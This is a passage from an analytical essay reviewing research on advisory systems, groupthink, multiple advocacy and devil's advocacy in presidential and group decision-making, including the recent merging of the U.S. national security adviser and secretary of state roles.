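To avoid relying on hand-picked cases, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War for seven symptoms of bad decision-making. The symptoms include looking at too few options, searching poorly for information, ignoring the risks of the favoured choice and never reconsidering rejected options. Outside experts separately rated each crisis's outcome for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Decisions with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

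A study of only 19 cases can detect little except a strong correlation. A correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and a result of exactly that size would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.76. The direction of the finding is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of its size.

David Welch challenged the coding in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989). He re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented of the 19 cases, and argued that newer evidence showed the sources behind its score were incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Whichever side was right about Cuba, the other 18 scores depend on thinner records, and later documents could change them too.

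In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Schafer and Crichlow then used the same 19 crises to study where the errors had come from. They identified five conditions, including the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of a tradition of methodical procedures. Both of these missing traditions are close to what George wanted the president and the custodian to supply.

In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They defined features of the decision process and coded each decision for them from case histories, while 21 foreign-policy experts rated the outcomes in a survey. Stress, shortage of time and other situational factors made very little difference to outcomes, but group structure and information handling were both significantly related to them. This is encouraging because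 presidents usually have more control over a group's structure than over its deadlines.

Their 2010 book, the most ambitious of these studies, covers 39 cases from nine administrations and 37 variables: 11 for the external situation, 11 for the group's structure, eight for its process and seven for the leader's psychology. Fulton reports that only one situational variable was statistically significant, while group structure and process again mattered, although some of the individual factors did not. By his reading of the tables, a leader's distrust of others' motives was the only trait that consistently harmed the process.

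Thirty-seven variables are a lot for 39 cases. If none of them had any effect and the researchers tested each against both outcomes, about four of the 74 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single factor. Schafer and Crichlow also measure success from one side's point of view, as they acknowledge, although the adversary's choices affect the outcome too.

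These studies score how well a group searched for information, weighed options and planned. None isolates the effect of George's whole system, including matched resources and a custodian. A president with a good staff and no formal advocates could score very well. The studies therefore support careful decision-making in general, and multiple advocacy only to the extent that it makes a president more careful.

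### George and Stern's verdict, and some reasons for caution

George and Eric Stern went through thirty years of this research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They reached three main findings:

1. Practices associated with multiple advocacy have helped to improve decisions and to uncover errors that presidents could avoid.
2. Presidents have applied the system unevenly, which makes it difficult to evaluate.
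3. The research suggests ways to fine-tune the system and to specify the conditions in which it works best.

George invented multiple advocacy, but his verdict on it is modest. The first finding concerns only "practices associated with" the system, such as bringing in a missing viewpoint, and he had little basis for claiming more because so few presidents had tried the full system. The second finding allows a defender to blame a bad debate on how the president applied the system, so no failure will count against the system unless someone defines proper application in advance.

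Hindsight is a problem for nearly all the evidence. In the 1987 and 2002 studies, outside experts rated the outcomes, so no one scored both the decision process and its outcome. But whoever scores the process has to rely on histories, and most historians knew the outcome when they wrote. They look for ignored warnings after a disaster and usually find some, but after a success they may see the same warnings as healthy debate. The 10 cases that Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed in 1992 have this weakness too because, as Esser explains, they scored each case from the point of view of the people who had written about it. Still, their results did not simply follow the outcomes, since the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern.

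Studying mostly famous cases also makes bad process look more dangerous than it is, because sloppy decisions that turn out fine rarely become famous and almost nobody studies them. Janis built his theory from four fiascoes and two successes, and scholars have reanalysed those decisions many times since.

Even if every case were coded perfectly, the presidents who held balanced debates might be careful leaders who would have done well anyway. Suppose that careful presidents get a good result in 70% of crises and careless ones in 40%, whether or not their advisers debate. Suppose also that careful presidents hold a balanced debate in 80% of their crises and careless ones in 20%. If the two groups face the same number of crises, those with a debate will end well 64% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%) and those without one 46% of the time (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%). Debate would appear to raise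 the success rate by 18 percentage points even though it had no effect.

The difficulty of the problem can mislead in the same way. Haney describes research by William Newmann, which found that presidents tend to take advice from fewer people as their terms go on. Newmann also found that they are likely to exert more control over the policies they care most about, partly by excluding people. If those policies are also the hardest, closed processes will have a worse record even if excluding people did no harm.

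Comparisons within one presidency, like the Kennedy and Carter cases, are the best way to separate the effect of debate from the effect of the leader's character, because they hold character roughly constant. Their results also look the most mixed. On the evidence so far, presidents who consider more options, check their information and reconsider rejected choices probably decide somewhat better. It is still unclear whether a full system of matched advocates adds much to that.

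### Should the system suit the president?

The political scientist Paul Kowert argued in *Groupthink or Deadlock* (2002) that the same advisory system can work well for one president and badly for another, whereas George wrote as if any president could use multiple advocacy. In Pfiffner's summary, "open" presidents such as Eisenhower do best with diverse and conflicting advice, while others, such as Reagan, are more comfortable with consensus and a smaller group of advisers. The two dangers are groupthink and deadlock. A president who dislikes conflict may respond to a fierce debate by putting off the decision, or by settling it later with two people he trusts.

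Mitchell found that presidents rarely change an advisory system once it is running. If they also choose systems that suit their temperament, a scholar who recommends multiple advocacy to all presidents will mostly persuade those who already like hearing advisers argue.

Reagan's advisory system suited his dislike of conflict, but that didn't mean it helped him decide well, and it made it easier for his staff to leave out people who objected. In the Iran-Contra affair, White House staff secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan's secretaries of state and defence had both opposed the sales, and the staff then kept much of the operation from them. According to Pfiffner, Burke thinks a proper broker might have reduced the damage.

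Schafer and Crichlow take a position between these. They disagree with Janis's view that loosening a group's bonds improves its decisions, and think the leader should ideally balance cohesion with contrary advice. In their data, self-confident leaders with a high need for power were more likely to get good results. Such leaders don't seem much like George's patient magistrate, though a confident president may find it easier to let advisers disagree.

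The argument that advising should fit the president's temperament is best treated as a limit on the form of the debate. A president who hates shouting matches can read opposing papers or hear the advocates one at a time, so long as each advocate sees what the others have submitted. Whatever the president's temperament, the president should know that a serious objection exists and the objector should have the relevant facts, because an informed decision requires both.

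### The National Security Council with one person in both jobs

The United States has moved far from George's design. On 1 May 2025 President Trump removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and gave the job to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on an acting basis. Martinez (2026) reports in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* that the appointment became permanent in September 2026. Before him, only Henry Kissinger, in the 1970s, had held both posts at once.

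The National Security Council has shrunk under Rubio. Most of its staff have traditionally been policy experts on loan from government departments. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Trump was relying less on the council's recommendations and more on Rubio, the envoy Steve Witkoff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others in his cabinet. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) named two deputies, including Andy Baker, who also remained Vice President Vance's national security adviser. In 2026 Michael Needham, Rubio's counsellor at the State Department, also became a deputy national security adviser, according to the Miami Herald's *Rubio aide Mike Needham promoted to top White House national security post*. In June 2026 the White House was preparing to replace the council's Europe chief, and some sources told Geo News, in *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*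 (2026), that the changes could tighten Rubio's day-to-day control.

Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped manage the council's papers and meetings under President Obama, writes that in the older system, committees of officials from different departments argued over a problem, settled what they could and passed the rest up to the deputies, then the cabinet members and finally the president. The national security adviser ran the process as an honest broker and sent the president several options. Adams-Smith writes that full council meetings are now rare and that a small group of informal advisers dominates policy.

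A White House official defended the change in *All eyes are on Rubio as he navigates the world* (Ordoñez, 2026), saying that this is "a top-down, not a bottom-up process" because Americans elected the president to carry out his own foreign policy. The official also said that holding both jobs makes Rubio more effective at carrying out Trump's directives. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the departments to make policy, but George also left the decision to the president. He was concerned with which options and objections reach the president beforehand, which an efficient system for carrying out orders does not address.

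Alexander Gray, the council's chief of staff in Trump's first term, offered another defence, telling NPR that an honest broker is less necessary when the president's advisers broadly agree. Moens's research partly supports him, since multiple advocacy did not produce a range of options when Carter's advisers agreed. But early agreement is also the first failure on George's list, and the one that most needs a broker to look outside the group for the missing advocate.

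Both sides have argued from results. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Emily Horne, a former council spokesperson, questioned how thoroughly the administration had considered the consequences. The White House official replied that stability in Venezuela answered such complaints. Adams-Smith blames the weakened council for several mishaps of early 2026, including a sudden closure of the airspace over El Paso and confused statements about the aims of the war with Iran, and thinks a rigorous process could have prevented all of them. ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) similarly links the smaller staff to worries about coordination with the military and the Gulf states. Adams-Smith has the stronger argument here, because a weak process would be expected to produce uncoordinated announcements. Still,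 presidents with very large staffs have also had bad wars and confused messages.

The United States no longer has a custodian who meets George's rules. He wanted the national security adviser not to advise on policy, defend it in public or carry it out, but the adviser is now also the secretary of state, whose job includes all three. When the State Department and the Pentagon disagree, the person who should ensure that both get a fair hearing also runs the State Department. Combining the posts goes further than even Destler wanted, since he would have kept a separate White House assistant.

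Rubio also has little time for the State Department because he is usually at the White House. Caputo (2026), in *Dan Holler, Rubio's "indispensable" adviser, leaving State Dept*, reports that Holler, an aide who has been running the department day to day, is now leaving. The department's views may therefore be less well represented in the debate, even though its secretary is closer to the president than most of his predecessors were.

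A president who wanted to keep Rubio in both jobs could give the custodian's work to someone else, such as the White House chief of staff, since that post has its own tradition of honest brokers. A deputy national security adviser would be a weaker choice, because a deputy who found that the Pentagon's case had not reached the president would have to raise it with Rubio.

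## Do groups decide better when someone is assigned to object?

Researchers cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis with different advisers, but they can run experiments with students and managers. They randomly assign an objector to some groups and not to others, then compare the decisions. In historical cases, leaders who arrange debates may also be more careful, which could itself improve their decisions. Random assignment avoids this problem. The drawbacks are that the participants are not ministers, and that someone has to judge which plan was better.

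### What the participants do

Suppose four business students have read a case about a troubled hospital and must recommend what its director should do. *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* (Roberto, 2001) describes three ways to organise their meeting, adapted from a 1986 experiment for classroom use.

Under the consensus method, the four students talk freely, look for common ground when they disagree, and continue until they reach a recommendation they can all accept.

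Under devil's advocacy, the four group members split into two pairs. One pair writes a proposal, such as closing the hospital's outlying clinics. The other pair looks for faults in every part of it. They might ask how anyone knows that the clinics' patients will travel to the main building. The four then settle on a recommendation.

Dialectical inquiry also uses two pairs, but the second pair writes its own plan. If the first pair assumes that patients will travel, the second might assume that they will go to a competitor, and so plan to keep the clinics and cut costs elsewhere. The pairs debate their assumptions as well as their recommendations before all four people agree on a final plan.

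Many of the older experiments involved no discussion. In what researchers call the expert approach, a participant read an expert's plan and then made a decision. In the devil's advocacy version, the participant also read a critique of the plan, and in the dialectical version, a counterplan. These experiments can show whether a reader decides better with a second document, but not how colleagues behave when one of them has to attack what the others have written.

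### From a real company to a simulated shop

The research began with a real dispute at a company called RMK Abrasives. The management scholar Richard Mason drew on a field study of the company in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) recounts that Mason found two groups of top executives with almost completely contrary views of the business and no time to test which was right. He presented both sides himself in a formal debate and showed that every ordinary operating figure he used, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret the figures, though they had thought they were arguing about the figures themselves. They then drew up a new plan.

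Mason had no comparison group, so the executives might have done equally well after one more ordinary meeting. They had also disagreed sincerely before he arrived, which makes his study closer to a test of multiple advocacy than of assigned dissent.

In one controlled test by Richard Cosier and his colleagues, which Simko describes, 108 undergraduates ran a simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, some received an expert's plan alone, some a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counterplan, and some no advice. Students who read the critique made more profit than those who received the plan alone or with a counterplan in all three markets the researchers set up, but they beat the students with no advice in only two. A critique may help mainly by protecting people from a bad plan, which people who never saw the plan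 would not need.

In a companion experiment, 84 MBA students made predictions after receiving advice that either conflicted or broadly agreed. They thought the conflicting advice was more helpful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. This is a good reason to distrust participants' opinions of a method, including officials' claims that a red team was useful.

Cosier and John Aplin also mailed a case and a committee report to planners at the charity United Way of America. Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to the plans from people who received the dialectical version, and found that these plans avoided risk.

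Ian Mitroff, who worked with Mason, objected that dialectical inquiry was a way for interested parties to discover new options through heated debate, whereas the "naive subjects" were choosing among options that a researcher had written. Cosier had already asked where medicine would be if it dismissed every study that lacked real subjects in real settings. Cosier was right that field studies with no comparison group could not show that the method worked. But the shop experiment did not test the method Mitroff described, because no one in it debated anything. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and thought this raised serious questions about how earlier experiments had set up both methods.

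### Groups that argue

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan restored debate in their 1986 experiment, which Roberto later adapted. Groups of MBA students analysed a business case by consensus, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, and management teachers and researchers judged the results. According to Simko, both conflict methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out assumptions better than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

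Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, replicated the main results with fast-rising middle managers. The conflict groups again made significantly better decisions and reported more rethinking of their own assumptions, but accepted the decisions less. This time the two conflict methods did equally well. When the managers used the methods more than once, their groups decided better and faster and members reacted more favourably, so part of the discomfort may come from unfamiliarity.

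*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members could do individually. Conflict groups produced better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Simko reports that the conflict groups beat even their best member. On average, a leader could therefore have done about as well by asking one randomly chosen adviser for a memo as by holding a consensus meeting.

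The finding about satisfaction is less secure. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with 16 groups of four undergraduates and eight groups of four managers, but used a computer game in which teams ran a company. Participants were more satisfied with the two conflict methods than with consensus, and seemed to find the structured debate in dialectical inquiry exhilarating. Perhaps people enjoy arguing more in a game that continues than over a case that ends with the meeting.

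Chanin and Simko also found that dialectical groups spent more on factories and research, and interpreted this as better long-term planning. That interpretation is generous, because a company can spend too much on research. The experiment with managers also had only two groups in each of its four conditions. If the method made no difference, both dialectical groups would still outspend both consensus groups by chance one time in six.

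Simko's dissertation tested dialectical exchange, a variation on dialectical inquiry in which each side writes a plan and then argues for the other side's. It did about as well as the ordinary version, and participants perceived significantly less conflict. In the border case, the defence minister would have to present the argument for monitors. That seems worth trying, though a minister who wanted the argument to fail could present it badly.

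### Schwenk's meta-analyses

By the late 1980s, experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had produced conflicting results. Charles Schwenk, who had run several of them, tried to resolve the dispute between the two methods in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), which converted the results of separate studies to a common scale and averaged them. He published another meta-analysis in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who were not.

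A cabinet can learn only so much from the 1990 meta-analysis because its result concerns individuals. A meta-analysis can compare only the conditions that experimenters have tested, and Cosier's experiments compared an expert's plan with the same plan plus a critique or a counterplan. The result therefore applies best to a president who reads a critique before making up his mind.

For that purpose, the comparison with an expert's plan is fairly sound. It favours the critique in one way, because readers who get a critique have more material as well as an opposing view. A stricter test would give the other readers a second document of the same length without any criticism. Separating the two effects matters more to psychologists than to a president, who gets both benefits by asking for a critique.

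The contest between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry is much harder to settle by averaging. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and got a result that conflicts with the one from 1986:

| Experiment | Did people work in groups? | Which method did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosier's simulated shop | No | Devil's advocacy, on profit |
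| Cosier and Aplin's charity planners | No | Dialectical inquiry had the most consistently low ratings |
| MBA students, 1986 | Yes | Dialectical inquiry, on assumptions |
| Schweiger and colleagues' middle managers | Yes | Neither |
| Chanin and Simko's business game | Yes | Dialectical inquiry, on long-term investment |
| Stone and colleagues' planning groups | Yes | Devil's advocacy, on assumptions, but it took longer |

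Devil's advocacy does better than dialectical inquiry when people only read, but neither method does consistently better when they work in groups. An average over all six experiments would mostly reflect how many of each kind were included. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since Mason's and found a similar split. Experiments favour devil's advocacy, case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry, and the results also depend on whether participants take an active part. The field studies should count for less here because, according to Simko, they did not compare dialectical inquiry with other methods.

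Cosier and Schwenk asked 96 undergraduates to predict companies' price-earnings ratios from three financial measures, with the help of a plan, a plan and critique, or a plan and counterplan. To explain the result with readers, they plausibly suggested that two opposing plans encourage people to choose between them, while a critique encourages people to go back to the data. If both plans are wrong, choosing well between them does not help much. Schwenk later found that students given both a critique and a counterplan did better than students with only the two plans, as did students with only the critique. Readers therefore seem to benefit from the criticism, and a counterplan is a poor substitute for it.

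### Getting people to say what they know

In most of these experiments everyone had read the same case, so an objector could improve the reasoning but could not bring out a missing fact. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave groups a murder mystery, devised by Garold Stasser, in which each member held clues that the others lacked. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task.

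Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, explains that the researchers asked one member of each group to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. The researchers did not observe what the advocates then did, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain. The instructions also went beyond attacking the favoured view. Encouraging colleagues to think differently is partly facilitation, which may explain some of the improvement.

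One possible explanation is that a challenge gives people another chance to mention what they know. In the earlier example of three advisers, the group heard on average 2.6 facts for soldiers and 2.5 for monitors, although most of the facts favoured monitors. Suppose questions from a devil's advocate give each adviser a second 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one adviser knows then comes up 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), and one that all three know comes up 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The group hears on average 3.9 facts for monitors and 3.5 for soldiers, so the balance is reversed even though the advocate supplied no new facts.

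In this example, an equally productive extra hour of ordinary talk would have the same effect, so researchers need to rule out that an objector helps only by making the meeting longer. Waddell and colleagues also warn that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a group most needs help. The members' initial views may matter too. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) found that a devil's advocate made groups less likely to persist with a losing investment when the members already disagreed.

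It is less clear how well the methods work when people do not meet in person. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk studied both methods in groups that communicated by computer and groups that met face to face. But Fjermestad found too few studies involving technology to support any general conclusion, and called for research on teams that work entirely online. More recently, Chiang et al. (2024) gave the role of devil's advocate to an AI system.

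### Would it work in a cabinet?

Governments differ from these experiments in ways that mostly make the objector's job harder. A student loses nothing by attacking a classmate's hospital plan, but an official who attacks the defence minister's plan may need the minister's support next month, and so has a reason to hold back. The minister, unlike the classmate, has a reputation resting on the plan, and so has a reason to resist criticism. However, high stakes could also make people listen more carefully to a good objection.

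Critics in laboratory experiments also have more support than most officials would. When four people divide into pairs, half the group is criticising the plan, and both halves have read the same case. The experiments with pairs are therefore weak evidence of how one legal adviser would fare against the defence ministry's forty analysts. Waddell's murder mystery experiment is closer to that situation because it used a single advocate, but that advocate's colleagues had no rank to protect.

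Fjermestad points out that the groups in the case and field studies had leaders, while those in the laboratory experiments did not. The four students in a laboratory group must agree with one another, but the president in George's model listens and then decides alone. A president might benefit more from the criticism because he wrote none of the plans, or he might ignore it, which one member of a group of equals cannot easily do.

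How researchers measured quality also matters. In the 1986 experiment, management academics marked the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both conflict methods make people examine their assumptions, so the groups using them practised what the judges would mark. A plan with well-argued assumptions is probably better on average, but no hospital tried these plans. The shop experiment avoids this problem by measuring profit, but its students didn't debate. Simko's simulated companies come closest to combining debate with a measured result, and dialectical inquiry did better than consensus there.

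Lower acceptance could be a serious problem in government, where a foreign minister who does not accept a decision can delay it for months, as Destler feared. Laboratory participants only report their acceptance on a questionnaire and do not have to carry out the plan. Roberto suggests using the conflict methods for unclear problems and consensus for routine ones, where speed and commitment matter more. George similarly believed that quality should come first in grave decisions that a leader cannot reverse.

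Direct evidence from working organisations would be more useful than these adjustments, but intelligence agencies have been slow to collect it. They had used devil's advocacy and related methods for years before Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation. They proposed several ways to evaluate the techniques and ran a small pilot study, partly by interviewing analysts. Interviews are a weak test, since Cosier's MBA students preferred conflicting advice even though it did not improve their predictions. An agency could learn more by randomly assigning a devil's advocate to some of its routine estimates and later checking whether those estimates were more accurate than the rest.

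## Does assigned dissent work as well as sincere dissent?

Most experiments on devil's advocacy, including those in Schwenk's meta-analyses, compared an assigned critic with no critic. But a president can often hear from someone who sincerely disagrees. If the foreign minister believes that sending 5,000 soldiers will start a war, the president can listen to the minister instead of ordering the legal adviser to attack the plan. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has long argued that assigned dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent.

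### Why a believer is harder to ignore

Nemeth's theory starts with the power of a unanimous majority. She told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that in real juries the final verdict matches the first-ballot majority almost 90% of the time. In her view, a single dissenter frees the others to think, even if the dissenter is wrong.

The psychologist Serge Moscovici argued in 1980 that people who meet a minority opinion check the evidence for their own view as well as for the minority's. According to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), Nemeth argued that dissent also leads people to consider options that neither side has proposed. For this to happen, the dissenter has to believe the view, have the courage to state it, and keep stating it until the others begin to wonder whether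 they are wrong.

In Nemeth's view, someone known to be playing a role does not have this effect. The listeners know that they are watching a performance and that no argument will change the performer's mind. The defence minister can rebut each point and forget about it if the legal adviser attacks the troop plan on the president's orders, but if the foreign minister sincerely objects, the defence minister has to ask why a well-informed colleague thinks the plan is worth a quarrel.

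### The same words, with and without a role

Nemeth and three graduate students began testing the theory in 1998 and published the results in 2001. She describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much to award for pain and suffering in an injury case. They chose from eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and everyone started below $150,000.

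The researchers had written all the messages in advance. Each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. The third, "person B", also agreed in some groups. In other groups B argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted which side each one favoured and whether it was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read. People who had faced sincere dissent generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position, as if persuading themselves that they had been right.

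Nemeth compares the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so this result does not show that people would have been more open-minded with no objector. There is also no correct award for pain and suffering. If one person weighed both sides, another defended a low figure throughout, and both settled on $70,000, nobody could say which had decided better.

In the injury experiment, nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought, so perhaps an advocate who openly believed the assigned view would do as well as a sincere dissenter. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), using groups of four who discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections every time. In some groups she was a sincere dissenter. In others she was a devil's advocate, and the group knew she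 agreed with her script, knew she disagreed with it, or did not know what she thought.

The participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. It made no significant difference whether the group knew the advocate's own opinion or what that opinion was.

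The devil's advocate who agreed with her script is the most revealing case. She held the same beliefs as the sincere dissenter and typed the same words, and the group knew she believed them. She differed only in that the experimenter had asked her to object, so belief is not enough to produce the benefit. Listeners seem to respond to a person who chooses to object, and an AI adviser following instructions may be unable to make that choice.

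This is awkward for multiple advocacy, because a custodian sometimes has to invite people to argue, like the retired ambassador in the border case. According to Spirituality & Health, the Catholic Church did something similar after dropping the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983. It asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint, then heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

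Nemeth counts Hitchens as an authentic dissenter, although he too spoke by invitation. Presumably the difference is that the Church wanted his own opinion and did not assign him a role. If so, the custodian should introduce the ambassador as someone who disagrees, not as the devil's advocate.

### Managers who really disagreed

Nemeth used the same scripted arguments for assigned and sincere dissent, which isolates the effect of the role. But her participants read the objections on a screen, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that encountering a different opinion alone may not have the same effect as arguing about it in a group.

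Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied real differences of opinion among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They put the participants in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member favoured a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

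The researchers measured how one-sidedly each group looked for further information. Groups tend to prefer material that supports the option they already like. A cabinet leaning towards sending soldiers into a neighbouring country, for example, might ask for reports on that country's poor morale but never ask about its minefields. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy. Confidence was an important link between disagreement and reduced bias, probably because people feel less sure of their preferred option after hearing a colleague prefer another.

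The experiment was small. Its 201 participants formed 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations if the researchers divided them evenly. The participants did resemble cabinet members more than students do. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sincerity, because a colleague who really prefers another option may have better arguments for it than someone just assigned the role.

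Greitemeyer and colleagues used the same combinations in their study of losing investments, in which groups of three divided money between two options over a series of decisions. The devil's advocate reduced persistence only in groups that already disagreed. This may be because the procedure gives a real minority more chances to speak, while an advocate in a like-minded group has no ally.

Persisting with a losing investment is sometimes the better choice, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether persistence was rational. Suppose a government has spent $10 million on a bridge that will bring in only $6 million once finished. If finishing it costs another $4 million, the total loss would be $8 million, but stopping now would lose $10 million, so a group that gives up makes the wrong choice.

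### Did anyone get the right answer?

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues object that much of the research on dissent measures whether groups produce more thoughts and solutions or search for information more evenly. These may all help a group, but they don't show whether it decided correctly. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with a right answer, in which groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline.

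The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers created a hidden profile by dividing this information so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, but four good and two bad for each of the others. They then formed groups based on the students' stated preferences.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
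|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for like-minded groups, and mentioned 71% of the available information rather than 54%. Members of one like-minded group mentioned no facts at all. They found that they preferred the same candidate and chose that candidate. Most of the benefit of disagreement comes from the longer and fuller discussions.

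The result partly supports Nemeth, since disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. But the evidence for that is thin, because the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant if three of the 28 like-minded groups had found the best pilot instead of two. The extra benefit from a dissenter who is right is much clearer. However, few students favoured the best candidate beforehand, so the researchers could not assign them to groups entirely at random, and those students may have been better judges of pilots.

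Disagreement did not help in Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment, but the information they handed out did not reliably give people the intended preferences. Forming groups based on preferences people have already stated is a better test.

The pilot experiment had no devil's advocate. In Waddell and colleagues' murder mystery experiment, groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that talked freely. Both kinds of dissent can therefore help a group find the right answer when the information it needs is divided among its members. Because the two experiments used different tasks, they do not show which kind helps more.

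### Disagreement among executives

Sincere dissent looks much less useful outside the laboratory. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 78 articles about disagreement among companies' top managers. Strategic dissent here means differences over what the firm's strategy should be, as opposed to what it currently is. More dissent went with worse decisions and worse company performance, although most researchers had expected it to improve decisions.

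Rice Business Wisdom's *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes* explains that managers who feel they have been in a fight stop listening to the other side and share less information. A marketing director at odds with the operations director, for instance, may withhold marketing information that the whole team needs.

In a broader meta-analysis, *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025) combined 211 samples covering 17,667 teams of many kinds, whose members had reported how much they disagreed about their work. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between disagreement and team performance was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams. The correlation varied widely across settings, with the middle 80% falling between −0.48 and 0.30.

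Yuan and colleagues report that the average correlation between disagreement about the work and team performance has also changed, from −0.23 in De Dreu and Weingart's 2003 analysis to −0.01 in a 2012 update. Personal conflict is more clearly harmful, with a correlation of −0.28, and disagreement about the work is more harmful where it goes together with personal conflict.

Most of the studies behind the −0.09 figure did not measure decisions. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* has only eight samples for decision quality, with an average correlation of 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.67. That interval is compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit, so this broader evidence is not enough to support Samba and colleagues' finding of worse decisions.

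Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because executives may quarrel when their company is doing badly. Yuan and colleagues found a stronger link between disagreement and poor performance when researchers measured both at the same time, and when teams rated their own performance. Both patterns would make sense if failure causes some of the disagreement, or if unhappy teams rate themselves lower.

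### Better than silence, worse than conviction

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Schwenk compared people who had an assigned critic with people who had none. Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, and Samba and colleagues compared companies by how much their executives disagreed. An assigned critic can be better than none and still stimulate less thought than a sincere one. Sincere dissent can also do harm if it becomes a lasting feud.

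The evidence still conflicts on whether disagreement leads people to share information. It made the students share more, but it seems to make executives share less. The most likely explanation is that executives have more to lose. The students knew that one candidate was best and that each of them held unique facts, and all three could win a music voucher if the group chose correctly. They had no departments to protect, whereas a marketing director who helps the operations director win the argument may lose part of next year's budget.

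George's custodian is supposed to make ministers behave more like those students, for example by having the president order the defence ministry to share its photographs. The averages from companies cannot show whether this works, because they mix well-run arguments with badly run ones. But they are a good reason not to assume that a president who appoints rivals will get a useful debate without further effort.

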